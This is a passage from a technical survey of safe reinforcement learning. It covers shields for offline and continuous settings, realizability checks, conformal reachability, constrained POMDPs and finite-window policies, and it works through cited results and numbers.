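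In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of past data. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield for this case in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Someone must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and the method estimates intervals for the transition probabilities from the data. Tight intervals can require a lot of data. In a model with 800 possible transitions, 100 samples of an action determine its transition probabilities to within 0.22, at an overall confidence of 90%. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 takes about 48,000 samples.

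This shield allows an action if the agent could still reach a target safely with, say, 80% probability, assuming the worst probabilities in the intervals and the safest behaviour from then on. Over 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, the shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man task with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield were on average better than the average run without it.

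The guarantee is weaker than the one with a risk budget because the shield doesn't count risks the agent has already taken. Suppose an action causes a crash with probability 10% and otherwise leaves the robot in a perfectly safe place. The shield allows it every time, and after ten uses the probability that the robot has crashed is 65%. The theorem also assumes that some action always meets the threshold. When none does, the shield allows the least risky action and any that are almost as safe, but the guarantee no longer holds.

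### Dividing a continuous space into cells

To apply these methods to a continuous space, one can divide it into cells and treat each cell as a state. An action's effect depends on the agent's exact position within the cell, so the model must include a transition to every cell the agent could reach from any point in the current one. An action that is safe in this model is also safe in reality. But the model also contains movements the real system cannot make, so with coarse cells the shield may block every action.

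Suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 s, and the model divides distance into cells of 5 m and speed into cells of 1 m/s. Full braking for one step slows the car from 9.9 to 9.4 m/s, which is in the same speed cell. If the car was 10.2 m from a wall, it also crosses into the next distance cell. The model therefore contains a transition that moves the car one cell closer without slowing it down. The real car would need several steps to cross the new cell, but the model doesn't include the car's position within a cell, so the transition can repeat until the car hits the wall. This can happen at any distance and any speed above zero, so elimination deletes every state in which the car is moving, even 100 m from the wall.

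Speed cells of 0.5 m/s solve this problem because full braking then always moves the car to a lower speed cell. The modelled car stops from 10 m/s within 20 steps, but the modelled distance can still shrink by a whole cell at each step, so the shield requires about 100 m, while the real car needs 10 m. With distance cells of 0.1 m, rounding adds at most 0.1 m per step, and 12 m is enough.

Finer cells require more computation. A grid spanning 100 m in position and 30 m/s in velocity has 60,000 cells, which is manageable. A drone with a ten-dimensional state would need about 10 trillion cells, even with only 20 per dimension.

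The soundness theorem for the 2026 robust shield covers infinite models with a finite division of this kind. Its optimality theorem also requires each sequence of cells and actions to correspond to only one exact path. Random disturbances usually violate this condition because they send many exact paths through the same cells. A shielded robot would still be safe, but it might earn less reward than the best safe policy. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall (2024) considers the assumptions of classical shields too restrictive for many continuous tasks and instead gives probabilistic guarantees for an approximate shield.

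### Checking that an allowed action always exists

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the safety rules as formulas over real numbers, so their rules against collisions need no cells. Before deployment, a solver checks whether the rules $\varphi$ are realizable:

$$\forall o,h\ \ \exists a:\ \varphi(a,o,h).$$

The designers check that for every observation $o$ and every state $h$ of the shield's memory, at least one action $a$ satisfies all the rules. If the check fails, they have to change the rules. During operation, the shield replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one, or with any allowed one if finding the nearest takes too long.

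In one experiment, a simulated robot navigated unknown surroundings using 23 distance sensors. One rule forbids right turns when an obstacle is too close, and another limits each forward move to the free space ahead. With these rules alone, the robot sometimes moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. A further rule therefore forbids repeating a recent action in the same place. This can leave the robot stuck if the only moves that avoid a collision are ones it has just made.

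The loop rule divides the robot's position, direction and actions into cells to decide what counts as a repeat. With a memory of 100 steps and the coarsest cells for actions, the robot ran out of allowed actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the finest cells, this never happened in 500 episodes, but the solver showed that situations with no allowed action still existed.

No algorithm can perform this check for all rules that involve both time and real numbers. Kim and colleagues prove that their check always finishes if the quantities that the rules predict change deterministically, meaning that the current values and the action fully determine the next values.

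The check can also be too strict, as they acknowledge, because it includes states that a shielded agent would never reach. For example, a car heading for a wall 1 m away at 10 m/s has no safe action, so a rule against hitting the wall would fail the check unless the designers excluded such states, even though a good shield would never let the car reach them.

Two fully trained agents collided in 3% of runs without the shield and in none with it. Another agent, which received no sensor readings, collided in 78% of runs without the shield, in none with the collision rules, and in about 1% once the loop rule was added. Kim and colleagues attribute these last collisions to gaps in sensor coverage. The beams are about 15° apart, which leaves half-metre gaps at 2 m, wide enough to miss a table leg. Realizability guarantees that the robot can always obey the rules, but obeying them may not prevent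 every collision.

### How much can testing show?

The 500 episodes in which the robot never got stuck are weaker evidence than they seem. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n,$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After $n$ runs without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 500 episodes this is 0.6%.

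To claim a failure rate of at most one in a million runs, an operator needs about three million runs without a failure. If each run takes a minute, this takes 5.7 years of continuous testing. If one run fails, the operator needs about 4.7 million in total. The runs must also resemble real use, and the operator must start again after retraining the policy.

The same arithmetic applies to shields learned from data. A transition that never occurs in 1,000 samples may still have a probability of 0.3%. The robust shields therefore require prior knowledge of which transitions are possible, or a positive lower bound on the probability of any possible transition.

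### Using a learned backup policy

Proofs can support claims about much rarer failures if the model is correct. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, give such a proof for systems with known, deterministic dynamics and apply it to a simulated drone with a ten-dimensional state. Their method uses simulation to check whether the drone could still get to safety from its current state, rather than computing the whole safe set.

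A simple linear controller provably keeps a drone safe in a small region around an equilibrium. A neural network, called the backup policy, learns to bring the drone into this region quickly from elsewhere. A state counts as safe if, in a simulation starting from that state, the backup policy brings the drone into the region within a fixed time and the drone stays within all limits on the way.

The backup network needs no verification. A badly trained network reaches the region from fewer states, so fewer states count as safe, but each of those still has a working escape route. The final layer of the task policy replaces every proposed action with the nearest one that keeps an escape route open, using conditions similar to those for control barrier functions. If the drone starts in a state that counts as safe, it stays safe whatever the rest of the task policy proposes.

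In one test, the drone had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 m without exceeding 3 m. Over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, it never broke the limit. Its typical position error was 0.59 m, compared with 1.34 m for a hand-designed backup policy and 1.99 m or more for two earlier shielding methods. Some of this error was unavoidable because the top of the loop was above the limit.

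Yun and colleagues also removed the safety layer after training, and the drone then broke the limit in every episode. When they added the layer only after training, the drone was safe but its tracking was 41–45% worse. Training took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. The computation needed to simulate the escape route grows roughly with the cube of the number of state dimensions, whereas the number of grid cells grows exponentially.

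For a simpler vehicle with three state dimensions, they compared the result with a grid computation. With a longer simulation time, the learned backup policy recovered 98% of the largest possible safe set at the one speed they examined. This suggests that the method need not be very conservative, at least in small problems. They have not yet tested it on hardware or extended the proof to uncertain dynamics, such as those of a drone in gusty wind.

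### Verifying a trained policy

Another approach leaves the policy's actions unchanged and calculates where they could lead. A verifier takes a set of possible starting states, applies the policy and the dynamics to the whole set, and encloses the result in a simple shape, such as a box. It repeats this for each step. If no box touches an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that number of steps. As with cells, the boxes include states that the system cannot reach, and this error tends to grow, so such proofs usually cover only a short time.

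*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to systems whose dynamics are unknown and possibly random. A neural network learns to predict the next state, then takes its own predictions as input to produce a whole trajectory. Conformal prediction then provides a margin for the prediction error.

The margin comes from 1,000 real calibration trajectories. A simplified version records the largest prediction error in each trajectory and uses the 901st smallest of these 1,000 numbers as the margin. The prediction errors on a new trajectory from the same distribution then stay within this margin with probability at least 90%. This is true however poor the network is, but a poor network results in a larger margin.

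Two refinements account for errors that can differ between steps. One gives each step its own weight and uses 100 of the calibration trajectories to choose the weights. The other divides the 10% error allowance among the steps. With an equal division over 50 steps, each step gets 0.2%, and its margin is the second-largest of the 1,000 errors at that step. Beyond 100 steps, an equal division fails because the required margin would be larger than any error in the data.

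The researchers then draw $N=2{,}000$ new starting states and predict a trajectory from each. Let $v$ be the share of trajectories that stay clear of unsafe states even with the margin added. Their theorem states that the probability of staying safe for the whole period is at least

$$\Big(v-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $\alpha=0.1$ is the error allowance for the margin and $\delta=0.05$ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. The square root is about 0.03. Even if all 2,000 trajectories pass, the bound is only 0.83, so it cannot rule out failures in 17% of runs.

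Simple testing could give a much stronger result. If none of the 1,000 calibration trajectories broke a limit, the $3/n$ rule would put the failure rate below 0.3% without any model of the dynamics. The conformal method's advantage is that it measures how close each predicted trajectory comes to danger, so training can increase that distance before failures occur.

The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds for each starting state separately. Standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average across starting states, so the margin could always be large enough from most of them but never from a few. An easy fix is to subtract $\alpha$ in the bound instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$. This requires only average coverage and hardly changes the bound when nearly all trajectories pass.

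The ReCORS training algorithm rewards good performance, small margins and predicted safety, and gradually lengthens the period it tries to verify. The experiments covered seven settings, including driving in a lane, flying a drone and balancing a pole on a cart. In the pole task, the policy trained with ReCORS had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five other training methods produced a policy with a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

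In the drone tasks with simple limits, two of the other methods had guarantees that lasted about as long as those of ReCORS, but mainly because their drones learned to stay in place. In other tasks, some methods earned more reward than ReCORS but were far less safe. ReCORS rarely broke the limits in much longer test runs, which the theorem does not cover.

Every prediction starts from the system's exact state, and the policy also chooses its actions based on that state. Ma and colleagues call this assumption of perfect observation the most important open problem.

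## Expected-cost constraints when the state is hidden

A robot enters a corridor past a sign that shows which of the two exits at the far end is blocked. The corridor is twenty steps long and looks the same all the way. At the far end the robot's sensors show nothing about the exits, so it has to remember the sign.

A policy that reacts only to the latest reading can only guess. In *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments*, Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar (2018) note that methods designed for visible states can earn arbitrarily low returns when the state is hidden. They still study policies without memory, because finding the best policy with full memory is computationally very hard, and they design updates that provably never lower the expected return. However, these updates can stop at a poor policy, and no policy without memory can use the sign.

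In a longer corridor, the agent must remember more past readings, so no fixed number is enough for every environment. In general, the best policy depends on the whole history of readings and actions.

### Beliefs in place of states

The belief can again replace the history, which turns a constrained POMDP into a CMDP. The cost of an action is then its average cost over the hidden states, weighted by the belief, $c(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a)$. If the sign is right 90% of the time and indicates that the left exit is blocked, going left has an expected cost of 0.9 collisions.

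This CMDP has a linear programme like the one for finite states, with one unknown for each pair of belief and action. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, note that solving it exactly is usually intractable, because the agent may reach infinitely many beliefs. This can happen with only two hidden states. For the robot that watches a door through an unreliable camera, each "open" reading triples the odds that the door is open, and each "closed" reading halves them. No power of 3 equals a power of 2, so the odds never return to an earlier value, and a robot that only watches has a new belief after every reading.

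Duality still holds when the state is hidden. With finitely many observations and actions, the set of finite histories is countable, so the theory of CMDPs with countably many states applies. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) proves strong duality more generally. The hidden state may be continuous, and several agents with different information may act as a team, as long as there are countably many possible observations, finitely many actions and bounded costs. Under the Slater condition, an optimal Lagrange multiplier also exists.

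An optimal Lagrange multiplier for the cost constraint still exists, but finding the best policy for that multiplier means solving an unconstrained POMDP. Learning by counting visits to each history fails because the history gets longer at every step and never repeats within a run.

### Planning with a known model

An agent with a simulator can plan ahead from its current belief. CC-POMCP, a planner by Lee and colleagues, samples a possible hidden state, simulates a run from there and adds the result to a tree of possible histories. It scores actions by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and adjusts $\lambda$ after each simulation.

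A simpler planner, used as a baseline for CC-POMCP, rejects any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. Its early estimates were mostly too high, so it rejected every action and acted at random. In a simulated rover task with 3,201 states and a cost limit of 1, its average cost was 12.7, while CC-POMCP's was 0.79. CC-POMCP also stayed within the limit in a version with 7.4 million states.

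The convergence theorem for CC-POMCP applies only in the limit of infinitely many simulations, where $\lambda$ is either close to optimal or moving in the right direction. It gives no error bound for a search that has to stop after a second. The method also needs discrete actions. With continuous actions or observations, each node in the search tree has infinitely many branches, and planners usually add them a few at a time, as *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) explains.

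*Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla et al., 2022) bounds the error after a finite number of iterations. Its constraints are temporal logic formulas, such as one requiring a warehouse robot to always avoid hazardous areas and eventually complete its inspection. A small automaton tracks how much of the formula the run has satisfied, and its state becomes part of the POMDP's state. The limit then applies to the probability of satisfying the whole formula, not to an expected number of violations.

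The method solves a series of ordinary POMDPs with any existing solver and adjusts the multiplier between solves. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to approximate solvers. As with many finite methods, the result is a mixture policy.

### Violations that the plan allows

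An expected-cost limit can have a strange effect when the agent gains information during a run. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A has rocks with probability 0.5, and driving over them causes 10 units of wheel damage, so the expected damage there is 5. After a reading from a sensor that is right 80% of the time, the expected damage becomes 8 if the sensor detects rocks and 2 if it doesn't.

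*Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees*, a 2025 poster from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists the rewards and costs for a simplified version with a cost limit of 5. The rover can take tunnel B at once, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, or go to tunnel A and take a reading. It can then take tunnel A, for a reward of 12 and an expected cost of 8 or 2 depending on the reading, or turn back to tunnel B, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 5.

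The best policy under the limit is to go to tunnel A and drive through it whatever the sensor shows, which earns a reward of 12 at an average cost of $(8+2)/2=5$. Even when the sensor reports rocks, the rover drives in and accepts an expected damage of 8, although it could still turn back. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The constraint permits it because it limits only the average cost at the start, where the good readings offset the bad ones.

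Replanning after each reading does not help. A rover that replans with a limit of 5 turns back and earns nothing when it sees rocks, so its average reward is 6, whereas taking tunnel B at once would have earned it 10.

Ho and colleagues instead apply the limit to every history $h_t$ that the agent may encounter:

$$W(h_t)+\gamma^t V_c^\pi(b_t)\le d.$$

Here $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost so far and $V_c^\pi(b_t)$ is the expected cost still to come. Under this rule the rover takes tunnel B at once. If any policy satisfies the rule, some deterministic policy is optimal, and dynamic programming works again once the state includes the remaining budget.

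The ARCS paper tests its planner against a standard primal-dual planner for constrained POMDPs. The violation rate in the table is the share of runs in which the agent's expected cost exceeded its budget.

| Task | Standard planner: reward | Violation rate | ARCS: reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 | 0% |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 | 0% |
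| Rover collecting rocks | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 | 0% |
| Larger cave | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 | 0% |

Avoiding such violations barely reduced the reward in the rock-collecting task but reduced it by over a third in the larger cave. If ARCS terminates, the policy it returns is provably near-optimal and within the limits, but on some problems ARCS may never terminate. The limits also still apply to costs averaged over the possible hidden states. For example, after a good reading, a rover may enter tunnel A at an expected cost of 2, although in one case out of five it will find rocks and suffer the full damage of 10.

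### Short windows in place of full histories

All these planners need a model or a simulator. Zaccaria and colleagues prove the first finite-time bounds on both reward and cost for an agent that learns from its own experience. Their agent remembers only a window of the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ readings. With $l=2$, a window might be "safe, right, edge, up, edge". Each window becomes a state of a new CMDP. There are finitely many windows, so the linear programme, the duality proof and the table of action values all apply to this CMDP.

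The new CMDP is only an approximation. Zaccaria and colleagues define its costs and transition probabilities by giving each window its own belief, calculated with Bayes' rule as if the run had started at the beginning of the window. At the end of the corridor, the robot's true belief that the left exit is blocked may be 90%, but a window shorter than the corridor gives 50%. Both exits then have an expected cost of 0.5 collisions in the window model, and more training cannot correct this.

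They exclude such cases by assuming filter stability. There must be a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two histories $h$ and $h'$, any action $a$ and any reading $o$,

$$\|b^{h,a,o}-b^{h',a,o}\|\le(1-\kappa)\,\|b^h-b^{h'}\|.$$

The distance between two beliefs is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 if the beliefs are equal and 1 if they have no possible state in common. The assumption is that if two robots with different beliefs about where they are take the same action and get the same reading, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by at least a fraction $\kappa$.

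Random changes in the hidden state are one source of such forgetting, according to *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026). The corridor's exits never change, so the beliefs of two robots that read different signs differ just as much twenty steps later.

The door example shows how demanding the assumption is. A push opens a closed door with probability 0.8, so the robot's earlier belief hardly matters afterward, and the inequality holds with $\kappa=0.6$. But the assumption covers every action, including waiting. If a waiting robot starts with a belief of 0.50 that the door is open, that belief falls to 0.33 after one "closed" reading and 0.20 after two. An "open" reading raises these two beliefs to 0.60 and 0.43, so the gap between them grows from 0.13 to 0.17. Zaccaria and colleagues mention that a weaker condition over several steps would also be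 enough, but that does not help if the robot is allowed to wait indefinitely.

### How the error depends on the window

If the assumption holds, the window's belief differs from the true belief by at most $(1-\kappa)^l$, because $l$ shared actions and readings have worn the difference down. The expected reward or cost of an action then differs by at most $2(1-\kappa)^l$ between the window model and reality. The probabilities of the next reading differ by at most the same total, and a wrong reading leads to a window whose value may be off by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up both errors over a discounted run gives

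$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For every window policy, the expected return in the window model is within $\delta(l)$ of the true one, and so is the expected cost.

With $\kappa=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the error is $200\times0.5^l$. A window of 4 gives an error of 12.5, which is useless because no return can exceed 10. Getting the error below 0.1 requires a window of 11. With five possible readings and four actions, there are $5^{12}\times4^{11}$ such windows, or about $10^{15}$. At eight bytes per value, a table of action values would take up about 33 petabytes.

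| Forgetting per step, $\kappa$ | Window for an error below 0.1 | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 800,000 |
| 0.5 | 11 | $10^{15}$ |
| 0.1 | 73 | $5\times10^{95}$ |

The bound is somewhat loose because it allows average rewards under two beliefs to differ by twice the distance between the beliefs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the averages differ by at most the distance itself. The same correction applies to the next reading. Together, these corrections halve $\delta(l)$, but at $\kappa=0.5$ this shortens the window by only one step, which still leaves $5\times10^{13}$ windows.

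To compare the best window policy with the best policy overall, one must also show that for every full-memory policy, some window policy has nearly the same return and cost. This is difficult because a full-memory policy may act differently after two histories that end in the same window. Zaccaria and colleagues solve this with occupancy measures. They calculate how often the full-memory policy takes each action in each window, and use these frequencies as the action probabilities of a window policy. In a model where rewards, costs and transitions depend only on the window, the two policies have exactly the same return and cost. Going from that model to the real environment adds an error of at most $\delta(l)$.

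### A stricter limit for the window model

A policy that meets the limit $d$ in the window model may exceed it in reality by up to $\delta(l)$. The agent can rule this out by training with the stricter limit $\bar d=d-\delta(l)$.

But some policy must still be able to meet the stricter limit with room to spare. Suppose that a policy with full memory has a cost $\zeta$ below the real limit. The matching window policy may cost $\delta(l)$ more, so its guaranteed slack in the window model is

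$$\bar\zeta=\bar d-d+\zeta-\delta(l).$$

With the stricter limit, the slack is $\zeta-2\delta(l)$. If $\zeta=1$ and the other numbers are unchanged, the slack is positive only for windows of 9 or more.

### The learning algorithm and its two bounds

The algorithm is the usual primal-dual method with one set of action probabilities per window. The multiplier stays between 0 and $2/((1-\gamma)\bar\zeta)$. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the action values and the expected cost from runs in the real environment. These runs do not quite follow the window model, because the next reading depends on the hidden state and therefore on the whole history. As a result, the estimation error $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ includes a part that more data cannot remove.

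Let $K$ be the number of updates, and let $[x]_+$ stand for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On average over the $K$ policies, the expected return falls short of the best full-memory policy by at most

$$2\delta(l)+\frac{[d-\bar d+\delta(l)]_+}{(1-\gamma)\bar\zeta}+\frac{2(1+\bar\zeta)}{(1-\gamma)\bar\zeta}\,\varepsilon_{\text{est}}+\frac{C_r}{\sqrt K},$$

and their average cost exceeds the real limit by at most

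$$[\bar d-d+\delta(l)]_+ +2(1+\bar\zeta)\,\varepsilon_{\text{est}}+\frac{C_c}{\sqrt K}.$$

The constants $C_r$ and $C_c$ depend on the discount factor, the number of actions, the limit and the slack.

The stricter limit makes the first term of the cost bound zero but loosens the reward bound. For $\kappa=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\zeta=1$ and a window length of 11, the first two terms of the reward bound add up to about 2.6 out of a possible 10, even with perfect estimates and unlimited training. Bringing them below 0.1 takes a window length of 16 and about $3\times10^{21}$ windows. The reward bound also multiplies the estimation error by about 45 at a window length of 11.

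Both bounds apply to averages over training, so overcautious policies can offset unsafe ones. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that any particular policy, including the final one, is safe. Zaccaria and colleagues name last-iterate guarantees with safe exploration as a key direction for future work.

The proof uses a single window policy whose return and cost in the window model equal the averages over training. A deployable policy with the same guarantee therefore exists, but the algorithm does not compute it. Computing it would require averaging occupancy measures over all the windows.

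How much data is needed is also partly an open question. For a fixed window, Zaccaria and colleagues derive a number of steps that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the part of the target error that exceeds the permanent error from the window and the estimator. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 16 times as many steps. The derivation assumes that every policy during training keeps exploring enough for accurate estimates. The updates do not ensure this, because they can make an action so unlikely that the agent almost never tries it again.

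### The grid experiment

The test environment is the 7×7 grid with five possible readings. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise in one of the four directions at random. The reading is correct with probability 0.9 and otherwise random. The agent starts in the middle of the left edge and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal on the opposite side. Its expected discounted cost from unsafe cells may be at most 0.692.

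| Window $l$ | Number of full windows | Average reward | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

These are averages over the policies from 10,000 updates. Memory clearly helps. An agent that sees only the latest reading incurs about twice the permitted cost and earns less than half as much reward as an agent with a window of 4.

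For comparison, Zaccaria and colleagues used a planner with the exact model and full memory, which found a policy with a reward of 3.426 and a cost of 0.684. If the agent could see its position, the best reward within the limit would be 4.162, so hiding the position reduces the reward by about 18%. The window of 4 seems to come within 3% of the planner's reward, but its cost of 0.929 is 34% over the limit. Without any limit, the planner earned 3.898 at a cost of 1.302.

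The agents in the table trained with the real limit, not a stricter one. The theoretical correction was unusable because $\kappa$ was unknown, and at $\kappa=0.5$ and a window of 4 it would have set the limit to about −11.8. In a separate test with a window of 3, Zaccaria and colleagues lowered the limit by hand in steps from 0.692 to 0.336, which reduced the real cost but also the reward.

The main runs also calculated action values exactly from the window model. When the agent estimated them from simulated runs instead, reward and cost were generally worse. The step sizes also mostly differed from the theorem's. At 1,000 updates, the theorem's step size for the policy would have been about 380 to 3,000 times smaller. In a test with the theorem's values, violations fell further but the reward improved much more slowly.

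At these sizes the bounds give little information about the grid. For a window of 3, the measured slack in the window model is about 0.475. With this slack, after 10,000 updates, $C_r/\sqrt K$ is about 74, although no return can exceed 10, and $C_c/\sqrt K$ is about 3.6, five times the limit.

The grid also seems to violate the filter-stability assumption. The starting cell is six moves from the goal, and an agent never leaves the goal. If one agent is on the starting cell and another has read "goal" so many times in a row that it is almost certain to be there, their beliefs still have almost nothing in common after both take the same action and get the same reading. No fixed $\kappa$ above zero therefore satisfies the assumption, though the weaker condition over several steps might still hold. If each window belief started from the known starting cell, as the definition requires, an agent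 with a window of 4 could never assign any probability to being at the goal, so the experiments presumably used a more spread-out starting belief.

### Continuous readings

Zaccaria and colleagues assume finitely many hidden states, readings and actions, and leave continuous spaces to future work. Continuous hidden states may be less of an obstacle than continuous readings or actions, since the table lists readings and actions but not states. For problems without cost limits, *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) proves that the error still falls exponentially with window length under weaker stability conditions that suit continuous states better.

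Continuous readings are harder to handle because even a window with a single reading has infinitely many possible values. A laser scanner, for example, almost never returns exactly the same distances twice. Rounding each distance to one of ten values would still leave a 23-beam scanner with $10^{23}$ possible readings, even if the robot remembers no earlier ones.

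## Avoiding unsafe states when the state is hidden

To avoid unsafe states with certainty, the agent only needs to know the belief support, which is the set of hidden states that are still possible. Limiting average cost takes more information because it also requires the probabilities in the belief, and a window of past readings has to be long enough to reproduce them.

To see why, suppose that some policy never reaches an unsafe state when it starts from the belief $b$. Its probability of reaching one is an average over the hidden states, so

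$$\sum_s b(s)\,\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid s)=0.$$

A policy's risk from a belief $b$ is the sum, over all states $s$, of $b(s)$ times the risk from $s$. If this sum is zero, the risk is zero from every state with $b(s)>0$, because no term can be negative. The sum stays at zero when the probabilities change, as long as no new state becomes possible, so the policy is safe from every belief with the same support.

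The agent can also update the support without knowing any probabilities. If $B$ is the current support, then after action $a$ and observation $o$ the new one is

$$B'=\{s' : O(o\mid s',a)>0 \text{ and } T(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in B\}.$$

For example, a robot might move along a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 6 and a stairwell just past cell 6, at the east end. Each move takes the robot one cell, or two if it slides. Its camera shows a door in cells 2 and 5 and a blank wall elsewhere. The robot starts in cell 1 or 2. Going west is always safe because the corridor has a wall at its west end.

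| Step | Possible cells | Move | Possible cells after the move | Reading | Cells that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | East | 2, 3, 4 | Blank wall | 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | East | 4, 5, 6 | Blank wall | 4, 6 |
| 3 | 4, 6 | West (shield blocks east) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Door | 2, 5 |

At step 3 the shield blocks "east" because the robot might be in cell 6, where moving east would make it fall down the stairs. If a slide has probability 0.1 and both starting cells are equally likely, the robot is in cell 4 with probability 98.9%, but the shield would block the move even if that probability were 99.9999%.

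Even if each possible state is safe on its own, there may be no action that is safe in all of them. Suppose a robot on a conveyor belt must step off to the left or the right, and there is a drop on one side. If it knows which side, it can avoid the drop, but if it doesn't, neither action is safe in both cases. The elimination procedure behind ordinary shields therefore has to run over sets of states the agent might be in, called supports. A 7×7 grid has 49 cells but up to $2^{49}$ supports, about 563 trillion.

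A shield built on supports can also guarantee that a robot never runs out of battery, as *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) shows. For each support and action, the shield stores the lowest battery level at which the action is safe. If the robot knows only that the charger is either three or eight steps down a corridor, and each step uses one unit, it may set off only with at least eight units. Limiting expected consumption would not be enough, because the robot could stay within the limit and still run out between charges. The method assumes that the robot can read its battery level and recognise a charging station.

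### Shields during learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough study of such shields in deep reinforcement learning. The study used six grid tasks, such as reaching a goal without hitting moving robots. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical formulas true, computed each shield within a few minutes.

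The table gives results for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield also made learning faster in most tasks. In one task, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input helped less than the shield and did not make the agent safe, because it still had to try unsafe actions to learn that they were unsafe. In a task where the agent had to evade another robot, the shield barely improved the reward because the collisions it prevented were already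 very unlikely. In that task, the agent could also scan its surroundings to shrink the belief support when the shield blocked its other moves.

The shield needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. If the only rule is to avoid unsafe states, the model must include every possible transition. Extra transitions make the shield more cautious but not unsafe. The shields in the study also kept the agent out of dead ends, from which it could not be sure of reaching its goal. This requires a model with exactly the real transitions, because a transition that doesn't exist could make a dead end appear to have a route to the goal. Even then, the agent is certain to reach the goal only if it keeps trying every allowed action, and the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

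The model must also list correctly which readings are possible in each state, because a single omitted reading can remove the true state from the support. Suppose the robot in the corridor slides from cell 2 to cell 4, where a shadow looks like a door. Cell 2 is the only cell in the support with a door, so the support shrinks to that cell. The robot slides again, to cell 6, and sees a blank wall. This reading fits cells 3 and 4, so the shield allows another move east, and the robot falls down the stairs.

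Adding false readings to the model restores the guarantee but makes the camera useless to the shield. If the camera can report a door in any cell and miss one in any cell, however rarely, no reading can rule out a cell. The same is true of the 7×7 grid of Zaccaria and colleagues, because a tenth of its readings are random.

### Splitting a large problem

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into parts and compute a shield for each. In one example, they split an 8×8 grid with five traps into four quadrants. Each move takes the agent one or two cells. The model of each quadrant also includes the cells just outside it that the agent could reach in one move, and treats them as cells the agent can never leave.

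These border cells reduce the saving. A quadrant has 16 cells, but the agent can cross two of its sides and land up to two cells beyond, which adds another 16. Each part can therefore have up to $2^{32}$ supports, and all four together can have about 17 billion. This is still about a billion times fewer than the $2^{64}$ supports of the whole grid. Designers can also split a problem by function, for example by tracking fuel separately from collisions.

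Combining the shields is difficult when the agent may be on either side of a border. As with the conveyor belt, an action may be safe on one side and unsafe on the other, so the local shields have to share information about where the agent could be. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu state that the combined shield guarantees safety during and after learning, and works in environments about a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle. Agents with these shields also needed fewer training episodes than unshielded agents. The guarantee still depends on a correct list of possible readings, and a false reading near a border could also activate the wrong local shield.

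### Controllers with finite memory

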